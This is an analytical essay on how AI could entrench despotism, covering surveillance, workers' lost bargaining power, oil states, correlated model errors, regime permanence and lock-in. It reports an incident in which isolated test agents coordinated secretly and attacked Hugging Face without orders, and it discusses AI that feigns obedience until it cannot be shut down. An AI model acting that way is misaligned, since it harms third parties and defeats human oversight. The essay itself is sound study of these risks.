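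A ruler who can recognise his opponents may also have less reason to please everyone else. Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a dictator who cannot tell who hates him has to buy off the population broadly, for instance with public services. If surveillance identifies the people most likely to rebel, he can arrest them and spend less on the others. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems with changes over the same period in counties that did not. The systems led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods.

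Xu's comparison is valid only if the two groups of counties would have changed in similar ways without the systems. They might not have if officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble. Still, his result is worrying even for people who would never protest, because not knowing their opinions had given the government one reason to treat them well.

Both studies examined older technology, namely facial recognition cameras and databases that connect records. Newer language models could also read millions of private messages and summarise each person's opinions, which would probably reduce a government's need for informers. Such monitoring might work less well than it appears to, however, because people who know a machine is reading their messages can learn to write harmless ones.

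The studies also don't measure how well a ruler is protected against insiders, who have removed so many dictators. He could watch his generals with the same systems, and a plot is difficult to organise if nobody can hold a private conversation. But whoever ran the surveillance would learn everyone's secrets, including the ruler's, and would become a dangerous insider himself. If the ruler could trust an AI system, he could avoid this danger by giving it the work.

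### Whether AI agents would obey the ruler

An incident in July 2026 gave rulers good reason to hesitate before relying on AI agents. During a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without orders from OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

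METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. If so, they were neither turning against OpenAI nor serving it. A despot whose security forces behaved like this would be in trouble even if none of them was trying to replace him, because hundreds of agents would have taken part, without his knowledge, in a different operation from the one he ordered.

The incident is weaker evidence about AI agents in other settings. The test was about hacking, so it encouraged the kind of behaviour that went wrong, and an agent that processes tax returns might be much less likely to attack anyone. Some of the roughly 500 agents that did not join may never have seen the plan, so they are not clear evidence of obedience. But the incident shows that a powerful company cannot assume its agents will stay within their orders just because it wants them to.

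Disobedience by AI could sometimes protect the population. A system that refused to help with a massacre because the order was illegal would be doing what people hope a soldier would do. A system that ignored the order because it was pursuing a goal of its own would offer no such protection and might do something worse. A despot would want to remove both kinds of disobedience. He could try to remove lawful refusals by controlling how developers train the system, but hidden goals are harder to remove because he may not know they exist.

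A ruler could lose power to AI that only seems obedient, as the plotter does in Forethought's coup report. Such a system has a reason to carry out every order while people can switch it off, but no longer needs to pretend once they can't. Meanwhile, the ruler is using it to replace the soldiers, police and engineers who could switch it off. Each replacement makes him safer from human rivals but more dependent on the system.

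The same point holds in the simplified, extreme case where one AI system is the ruler's only essential supporter and nothing could replace it. W and S would then both equal 1, and the ruler would have to pay his entire revenue for its loyalty. An aligned system would not demand payment, and a misaligned one would not need to bargain with him because it would already be doing all the work of government.

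If capable AI systems rarely have hidden goals, or if tests can reliably reveal them, the ruler may be safe. Progress in alignment would then protect him as well as everyone else. It would also remove one of the few dangers that might discourage him from replacing people.

A ruler might have AI systems from different developers check each other, much as dictators have long kept rival armed forces. But the July agents were also supposed to be separate, and they found a way to cooperate. Systems with different designs and training might be less likely to cooperate, though nobody has tested this in anything like a government.

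The other obvious precaution is to keep some people who can shut the machines down. They would need real access to the computers and enough independence to act when a system's reports looked wrong. But they could also shut the machines down to remove the ruler, so he would have to secure their loyalty the same way earlier despots secured their generals' loyalty.

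## How people lose their bargaining power

Soldiers and officials can refuse a ruler's orders. Most people are neither, and their bargaining power comes from their work and taxes. A ruler who depends on these has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to pay taxes. The central argument about marginalisation is that states have served their people partly because of this dependence, and that AI could end it.

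*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people keep governments and markets roughly in line with what they want. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is an unintended pressure that exists because states and firms cannot function without human labour and thought, so they cannot let people fare too badly. States had a reason to pay for schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended pressure matters more than elections do, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

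Causes other than the need for labour also led governments to provide for their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) credits the liberal ideas of the Enlightenment and the growth of wealth, since earlier societies could not have afforded to do much for their poor. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) attributes the welfare state to fear of socialist revolution, and a government acting on that fear spends money to prevent unrest rather than to obtain labour. AI would probably add to wealth and need not change anyone's ideas, but it directly threatens the economic incentive to provide for people. It would also weaken the fear of revolution if machines did the policing.

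### From automation to neglected schools

People could begin to lose their bargaining power through ordinary business decisions. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. Competitors that switched to AI would undercut a firm that kept its staff out of loyalty. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring beginners first and then to dismiss people at increasingly senior levels. Regulation, trade unions and sceptical managers could slow this, and physical work would probably last longer because robots lag behind software.

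Wages pay for much of modern government, through taxes on income and on what people buy. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on companies made up only 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022. There are no wages to tax when an AI system does the work, so a government whose taxpayers were replaced by AI would have to tax the companies that own or use it. The government might collect more money, but its revenue would then depend on data centres and hardly at all on whether its citizens could earn a living.

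Strikes would lose their force at the same time, since an employer who can run a factory with machines has little reason to negotiate. The power to stop an economy might pass to somebody else. Carvalho explores a "tail risk", an outcome that may be unlikely but would be disastrous, in which AI companies gain that power. If a country relied on a company's systems, the company could harm it by cutting off access, much as a general strike does.

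Public services would suffer next. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well still want human teachers, but a government would have no economic reason to fund schools, because the pupils would never repay the cost in taxes. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment in training could fall even before AI can do the work, because firms and students have little reason to invest in learning a profession they expect AI to take over soon. A ruler would still provide electricity, roads and ports, because data centres and robots need them, just as rulers who depend on oil revenue pay for the infrastructure to export it.

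### A general strike in numbers

A small example shows when a ruler would give in. Suppose a country's output is Y = 100, all of it at the ruler's disposal, and people's work accounts for a share h. They threaten to stop work for a year unless he grants concessions that cost him C = 20. If he refuses, he loses hY. If he concedes, he loses C. He therefore gains by conceding when

hY > C, or h > C/Y = 0.2

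Conceding leaves him with 80 in either case. When h is 0.6, refusing leaves him with 40, so he gives in. When h is 0.1, refusing leaves him with 90, so he lets them strike. A value of 0.6 is realistic, since Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. It probably understates how much production workers could stop, because most machines also stop when nobody operates them.

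Machines can weaken a strike even before they have taken over the work. If machines in reserve could supply a fraction r of what the strikers normally produce, the ruler would lose only h(1 − r)Y in a strike.

| People's share (h) | Fraction machines could replace (r) | Cost of a strike | Left if he refuses | Left if he concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 12 | 88 | 80 |
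| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 80 |

In the second row, people still do most of the country's work, but the ruler does better by refusing. Workers could therefore lose their bargaining power before they lose their jobs, and employment figures would be a poor warning of this.

People's share of output can also fall without weakening their bargaining power. If AI raised output to 600 but could not do any of the work that people do, they would still produce 60, although their share, h, would have fallen to 0.1. A strike would deprive the ruler of 60, so he would still grant concessions worth 20. People's bargaining power depends on whether he can replace what they produce, although a ruler with 540 left to live on could also wait until the strikers ran out of food.

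The example leaves out most of politics. Voters can remove an elected leader whether or not they produce anything. People who own the machines have a claim on output even if they do not work, and could live on it during a strike. A ruler who cared about his subjects might spend the 20 without any threat. Rebels might destroy machines worth far more than their labour, while a ruler might find it cheaper to force people back to work than to satisfy them. The example also treats all workers alike and assumes that they strike together, but a few engineers who keep the power stations running could stop far more output than the same number of other workers.

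### Who would hold the power instead

Writers who accept this argument disagree about who would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think it may be no human at all. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, ministries to save money and armies to match their enemies, and none of them has to want power over the public. Politicians come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. People still vote and politicians still hold office, but neither group decides much. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked, so alignment in the narrow technical sense would not prevent it.

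Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people may be richer than today, thanks to dividends or state payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. When it is absolute, people cannot meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge, at least for a while, but only the people who control states, AI companies and other large holdings of capital. Under what they call the intelligence curse, these people lose their incentive to invest in everyone else once AI does the work. This can happen without cruelty, because the powerful spend money where it earns a return and ordinary people no longer offer one. In the best case Drago and Laine foresee under current trends, everybody lives well on the proceeds of AI, but anyone born without capital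 has almost no chance of affecting the wider world.

Dean Ball is more concerned with the state. He helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and then joined OpenAI to lead its new Strategic Futures team, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He opened the team's blog on 20 August with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which gives his own views rather than the company's. Ball argues that rulers have always had to bargain with the people who fought, administered and paid taxes for them. He thinks autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could remove that need, so people might keep their elections and written rights but still lose control over their lives. The essay sets out questions for his team and offers no new evidence, so it is notable mainly for coming from inside a leading AI developer.

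The possible remedies depend on where the neglect comes from. Voters or courts could in principle restrain a few owners who were neglecting everyone else. But if the neglect came from thousands of separate decisions, replacing the people at the top would change little, because their successors would face the same pressures.

### The evidence from oil states

No country has yet managed without its people's labour, but some governments have relied largely on oil for income. Political scientists call a government a rentier state when much of its income comes from rents, such as foreigners' payments for its oil, rather than from taxes on its citizens. If the bargaining-power argument is right, such governments should be less accountable to their people.

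Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tend to make states less democratic. Earlier research had concentrated on the Middle East, where nearly every government had been authoritarian since independence, so it was hard to separate the effect of oil from that of religion or colonial history. Ross compared a much wider set of countries and allowed for other differences between them.

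Ross considered three explanations for why oil wealth might hinder democracy. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and hand out favours, which reduces the demand for accountability. They can also spend more on internal security. And growth that comes from oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy. Revenue from AI could plausibly work in all three ways. The claim about taxes is disputed, however. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes had provoked revolts there, but no pressure for democracy.

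Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) found no evidence of a resource curse, contrary to Ross. A country may have weak institutions for old reasons that no dataset records, and those reasons could explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to examine changes within each country over time, while allowing for events that affected all countries in a given year.

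Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined this analysis in *The Big Oil Change*. A series that begins in 1800 has its own weakness, because many oil-producing governments took control of the industry only around the 1970s. If oil protects rulers by filling the treasury, it should have had little effect before then, and an average over both periods could hide a later effect. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) argued that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. He was defending his own side of the dispute, but this narrower claim is also the more plausible one. A ruler with an independent income should be harder to remove, though it does not follow that new wealth would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

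Oil money does not determine how a ruler treats his people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource rents, slightly above $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept the oil wealth for itself. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. If so, Omanis had leverage that did not depend on their work. Drago and Laine doubt that such leverage would survive advanced AI, because a state with thorough surveillance and cheap armed drones could stop most uprisings.

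Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. In Ross's figures, mostly for 1995, its fuel exports equalled 13.46 per cent of its economic output, the sixteenth-highest share in the world. It has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest civil service long before it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

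Norway's experience is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a large income from oil, but much weaker evidence that one could survive having no need for its workers. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still has to raise most of its money elsewhere, much of it from people who work.

AI could be worse for a population than oil, because an oil state still needs clerks, soldiers and engineers, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. But AI could be better in that its profits would go first to private companies. Ross explains that exporters of farm products do not normally count as rentier states, partly because the money goes to private producers and not directly to the government. If many firms and millions of shareholders received the profits from AI, a government would have to bargain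 with them for its taxes. If one company or the state received the profits instead, it would be in much the same position as a ruler with an oil field.

### Protections that do not depend on work

Widespread ownership is the most direct answer to the argument, since people who own the machines do not need wages. Every citizen could hold shares in AI companies or receive dividends from a fund like Norway's. However, shareholders cannot put pressure on a ruler by withholding their shares, as workers can by withholding their labour, because the machines keep running. Their claim to the output is worth only what the courts will enforce. Ownership could protect people well against poverty, but much less against a government that controlled the courts.

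Broad ownership is also unlikely to come about by itself. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, which attributes all large past reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or epidemics. Writing in Mint in 2026, Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, proposed a more peaceful method, a special wealth tax on the super-rich that would fund payments to people below a certain income. He fears that a handful of very rich people could otherwise use AI to end democracy and establish a repressive global state. Governments would have to introduce such a tax while they are still strong enough to collect it.

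Constitutional rights might outlast the conditions that produced them. The right to vote is especially useful because a politician who wants another term has to please pensioners and the unemployed as well as workers. Drago and Laine name voting among the reasons states look after people, and automation does not remove it directly. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government that needs little from its citizens also loses little by reducing their liberties. In the past, governments that did so risked strikes and unpaid taxes. Without those risks, rights would depend more on leaders' restraint and on institutions that can check one another. Many leaders respect rights out of conviction or habit, so the rights might last for generations, but they would be much harder to win back if a single leader took them away.

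Rich countries also spend heavily on people who do no paid work, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This is good evidence against the simple claim that governments help only those who are useful to them. Children are future taxpayers, but most ninety-year-olds will never work again. Sympathy and a sense of justice surely explain part of this spending. But pensioners also vote, most workers expect to grow old, and people who cannot work often have relatives who can. These groups have lived in societies where other people had bargaining power and used some of it on their behalf. Nobody knows how generous a government would be if no one had bargaining power.

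Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that redistributes the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over the people who receive it. The government can cut off the income of citizens who live on its payments, and they have no taxes to withhold in response. The energy certificates proposed by the American technocrats would have given an administration the same leverage over everyone on the continent.

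### One ruler or many competitors

People could lose their influence as completely when many states and firms compete as when a single authority rules, though for different reasons. Drago and Laine argue that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that did not. Leaders who sincerely wanted to protect their citizens might therefore feel unable to adopt such a policy.

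A ruler of the whole world would have no rivals to give him a reason to spend less on his subjects. If AI raised output from 100 to 10,000, concessions that cost 20 would take only 0.2 per cent of it, and a ruler with even slight sympathy for his subjects might pay for them. His subjects could then live comfortably, though their powerlessness might still wrong them. But nobody could make him pay, and nobody could leave for a better-governed country. A despot who ruled one country among many might treat his subjects worst of all, because he would have a reason to save money to compete with his rivals and would face no voters who could press him to spend it on them.

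Most steps in the argument could happen without a despot. Firms replace workers to save money, the tax base shifts as they do, and strikes weaken once employers can replace strikers with machines. Neglecting public services is easiest for a ruler who can ignore voters, but an elected government could also come to neglect them if it listened to AI companies more than to the public. Abolishing elections, confiscating people's shares and crushing a revolt do require someone who controls the state's use of force.

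Competition could make that person's task easier, because people who have already lost their economic leverage have fewer ways to resist him. He could also take that leverage away himself. A firm replaces workers when machines are cheaper, but a ruler might do it at a loss because machines do not strike. If his people produced 60 per cent of output and demanded concessions worth 20 units a year, he would gain by spending less than 20 units a year on machines that made a strike harmless, even if he never used them.

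## How one ruler's mistakes spread and last

A ruler who does not have to bargain with anyone can make a mistake that nobody has the power to stop. Suppose a country has 50 regions, and anyone who sets farm policy has a 10 per cent chance of causing a famine. If each region decides for itself, about five will starve on average, but the others can send them food, and people can compare harvests to see what went wrong. If one authority decides for all 50, there is a 90 per cent chance that no region starves and a 10 per cent chance that all of them do. The average number of famines is the same, and the single authority usually does better, since 50 separate regions would almost never all avoid famine. But when the authority fails, no region has food to spare, and none has tried another policy that the rest could adopt.

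A ruler could lower the 10 per cent by asking many advisers before he decides. How much they help depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Why a hundred advisers can count as two

Imagine n equally accurate advisers who each estimate next year's harvest. Let σ² be the variance of each adviser's error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. If the advisers were independent, it would be only σ²/n. The group is therefore worth

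n<sub>eff</sub> = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. A hundred advisers count as 100 when ρ is 0, as about 2 when ρ is 0.5, and as 1 when ρ is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling from the same formula: if ρ is positive, the group can never count as more than 1/ρ, however large it grows. At a correlation of 0.5, a million advisers still count as two.

The formula leaves out any bias that all the advisers share on every question, such as a habit of overestimating harvests by a tenth, and averaging doesn't remove it. If officials have falsified the harvest figures, advisers who rely on them will share the error, however much the advisers differ.

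A government staffed by copies of one AI model would almost inevitably have a high ρ, because every copy has the same training. Researchers have recently measured how high ρ is.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 freely available models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Across 529 questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a typical correlation of 0.91. The copies did not influence one another, but each question led them all towards the same wrong answer. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging 30 unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent.

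Three rounds of debate among the copies cut the spread of their answers by 93 per cent but left their shared error almost unchanged. A ruler who watched such a debate might easily take his advisers' consensus as a sign that they were right.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had copies of a small model bet on answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, and the market was no more accurate with 40 copies than with 5. Part of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one larger model, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. A ruler who trained every system to suit his own preferences might make them even more alike, though nobody has tested this.

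He could instead consult models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence in each pair related to the first. The correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine agreed on 319 of the pairs, and they were wrong about 9.1 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about roughly 0.02 per cent. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on such tasks, about twice as many as the nine models.

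Governments also need forecasts and legal advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 forecasts, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so on many questions the majority outvoted a model that had the right answer.

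| Advisers and task | Correlation of errors (ρ) | What 100 of them would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 9 |
| Models from seven families, comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Different small models, estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Copies of one small model, common misconceptions | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Three companies' models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Copies of one small model, estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |

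The tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, and the experiments with copies used small models that are much weaker than the best systems of 2026. Better models would make fewer mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models, found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

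Some results are more encouraging. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on everyday calculations and found that their failures overlapped only in part, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.65. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li found that 32 models counted as about two votes when they considered only whether answers were right or wrong, but as 4.2 to 6.5 on a measure of how varied the errors were. Replacing one or two members of a smaller panel made its errors at least a quarter more varied without reducing accuracy.

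A sensible ruler could therefore get better advice by choosing his models carefully, but he would have a political reason not to. Varied advice comes most readily from independent developers, who can refuse to serve him. Insisting on systems he had trained himself would reduce the risk of refusal but leave him more exposed to error.

Shared errors would also affect people who deal with the government. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job. But an applicant whom one model misjudged was likely to do badly with the others too, and under technological despotism there would be no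 other employer to try.

### When leaders die in office

Some historical evidence suggests that results vary more under rulers whom nobody can overrule. Comparing a country's growth under different leaders is misleading, because voters and generals often remove leaders when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared growth in the five years before and after each one.

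Economic growth changed more around these leaders' deaths than at other times in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make an economy about 50% larger after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. They detected no effect in democracies.

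The study shows that growth depends a great deal on which autocrat a country has. It doesn't show that autocrats are bad for growth, because on average growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. The effects were clearest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. They did not appear in the poorest countries, perhaps because weak states could not carry out their leaders' wishes. If that explanation is right, a ruler with an obedient machine in every office might affect his country more than any of these autocrats did, for better or worse.

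Later research casts doubt on how well anyone can measure a particular leader's effect on growth. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effects of 650 leaders and found that only about 45 were statistically significant. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a significant effect. The quality of autocrats did seem to vary more, but growth in autocracies also varies more for other reasons, which makes a leader's contribution harder to measure. Average growth during a leader's time in office was such a poor guide to the leader's effect that assuming no leader had any effect would be more accurate.

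These results are compatible with those of Jones and Olken, because Easterly and Pennings start by assuming a similar variation in leaders' quality. In *Leadership or luck?* (2021), Berry and Fowler applied a test designed to separate leaders' effects from chance, and still found that political leaders had significant effects, particularly outside democracies. The extra variation under autocrats is therefore probably real. But people could not safely choose a despot by his record, nor could he tell from growth figures whether his policies were working.

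A ruler might also have less time to discover his mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

### How regimes end

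A mistake can kill millions of people without endangering the ruler who made it. Mao was still chairman of the Communist Party when he died in 1976, long after China's great famine. So the harm a ruler can do depends partly on how long his regime lasts. If a regime has the same probability p of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
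|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A real regime's risk of collapse changes from year to year, and nobody knows how large it is. This uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and stays the same for a century. The regime's chance of lasting the century is about 0.6 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so its overall chance is about 45 per cent. If the yearly risk were certain to be the average, 2.55 per cent, that chance would be about 8 per cent. Even people who think a permanent dictatorship unlikely should therefore take the possibility seriously, unless they are confident that the risk of collapse would stay high.

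Autocracies end through a ruler's death, a struggle over the succession, a revolt, a coup or defeat in war. Of these, AI could do the most to prevent coups and revolts, because surveillance would expose many plots and reliably loyal machines would not refuse orders.

Death is harder to prevent. Of the 1,108 leaders in Jones and Olken's data, 105 died in office: 65 of natural causes, 28 by assassination and 12 in accidents. AI bodyguards might stop many assassins, but a human ruler would still grow old unless AI also brought enormous advances in medicine. An AI ruler would not age, and if it ran on computers in many places, destroying one computer would not shut it down.

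Succession is dangerous because courtiers can defect to a named heir, or fight after the ruler's death if he names nobody. AI could solve much of this problem. The ruler could instruct his machines to start obeying the heir at the moment of the ruler's death, so the heir would need no allies beforehand and would have the whole army afterwards.

A ruler's heir would have his own opinions. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death. Samora Machel built a one-party communist state in Mozambique, and after he died in 1986 his successor moved the country towards free markets and multiparty elections. But in North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice without any comparable change.

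AI is least able to protect a regime from foreign defeat, since the enemy can have AI too. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 5 per cent risk of falling each year, with 2 points from coups and 1 point each from succession, revolt and war. If AI removed every danger except war, the yearly risk would fall to 1 per cent, but the regime would still have a 63 per cent chance of falling within a century. Unless it governed the whole world, a regime that had removed its domestic threats could well fall to a foreign enemy.

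### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan considered how a regime might escape these dangers in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that the worst regimes of the twentieth century softened mainly because new leaders were less committed than the old ones, as happened after Stalin and Mao, and that the existence of freer and richer countries also weakened belief in the system. Technology might remove the succession problem, for instance by greatly extending a ruler's life or by letting a regime screen future leaders for signs of independence. Under a world government, there would be no freer or richer countries left for people to compare with their own.

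Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. Nobody could defend the exact numbers, but 25 per cent is 250 times 0.1 per cent, so his estimate of the risk depends heavily on whether rival states survive.

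People can usually learn from a disaster and prevent the next one, but they might never get that chance if such a regime arose, because it could be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among existential risks, meaning those from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

### Keeping a ruler's goals in force

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that competently pursued them, for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim that such a lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. It would require AI that developers could reliably align and an institution strong enough to defend itself against everyone else.

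Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. A ruler could instead store his goals in AI systems that understood them. He could keep copies in many places so that no single disaster would destroy them all. The copies could check one another for damage, and if one copy's goals began to change, the others could restore it from an earlier version. If such systems ran the army and the government, the regime would never have to persuade a new generation of soldiers or officials to carry on.

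Keeping several copies of a piece of information makes it much less likely to be lost. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it, a majority vote among them will be wrong only about three times in a million. More copies would make errors rarer still.

A vote among copies of the system corrects errors only if the copies' errors are independent. If developers made a mistake in the original system, every copy has it, and the vote will confirm it. Restoring an earlier version restores the mistake too. The copies may also share a security flaw, so an attacker who found a way into one machine could enter all of them. Such a fault might bring down a regime that had survived every rebellion, or it might leave the regime in power but pursuing something its founder never wanted.

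Events that the ruler did not foresee could change his goals more slowly. Suppose he orders his machines to protect "the nation" and then dies. Centuries later, the machines have to decide whether the nation includes people who have left the country, or conscious machines, and each decision affects how they interpret the next case. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could consult stored minds that understood the original goals, and restart them from the same state each time. This would keep the answers consistent, but it would let minds with no experience of the new world decide what the goals meant there. The regime would need systems that kept learning about the world for centuries without their goals changing, and nobody knows whether developers can build them.

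Even a world government might eventually face rivals it could not reach. If it sent machines to settle other stars, its orders would take years to arrive, and a colony whose aims had drifted could arm itself before anyone at home knew. The government could avoid this danger by never leaving the solar system, but that would not prevent a threat from an alien civilisation, if one exists. A despot who ruled only one country would have rivals in other countries, so the argument that lock-in would be permanent is far weaker in his case.

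A living ruler could also choose to reform. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had inherited an authoritarian government in Taiwan from his father, ended almost four decades of martial law in 1987. Obedient machines might make reform easier, because they would carry out an order to hold free elections as readily as an order to cancel them. Human subordinates often resist reform. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev because they opposed his reforms.

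Long security may or may not make a ruler more willing to reform. If he feared that he or his heirs might weaken, he could instruct the machines to reject any later order to share power. Past rulers' successors could ignore such an instruction, but reliable machines would keep enforcing it after his death. A cautious ruler might still hesitate, since he would also be unable to correct his own mistakes.

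## The argument that safety requires a single authority

Technology keeps giving individuals and small groups more power to do harm. If one of them could someday devastate a civilisation, safety might require an authority able to stop anyone anywhere. Such an authority would be a terrible risk if nobody could correct its mistakes, but a world in which nobody can stop anyone else might be even riskier.

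### Drawing from the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

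Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which people can make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and a battery. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imaginary history, a government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. If it confiscated batteries, people would hide some. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

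Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

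Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type and example | How devastation comes about | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
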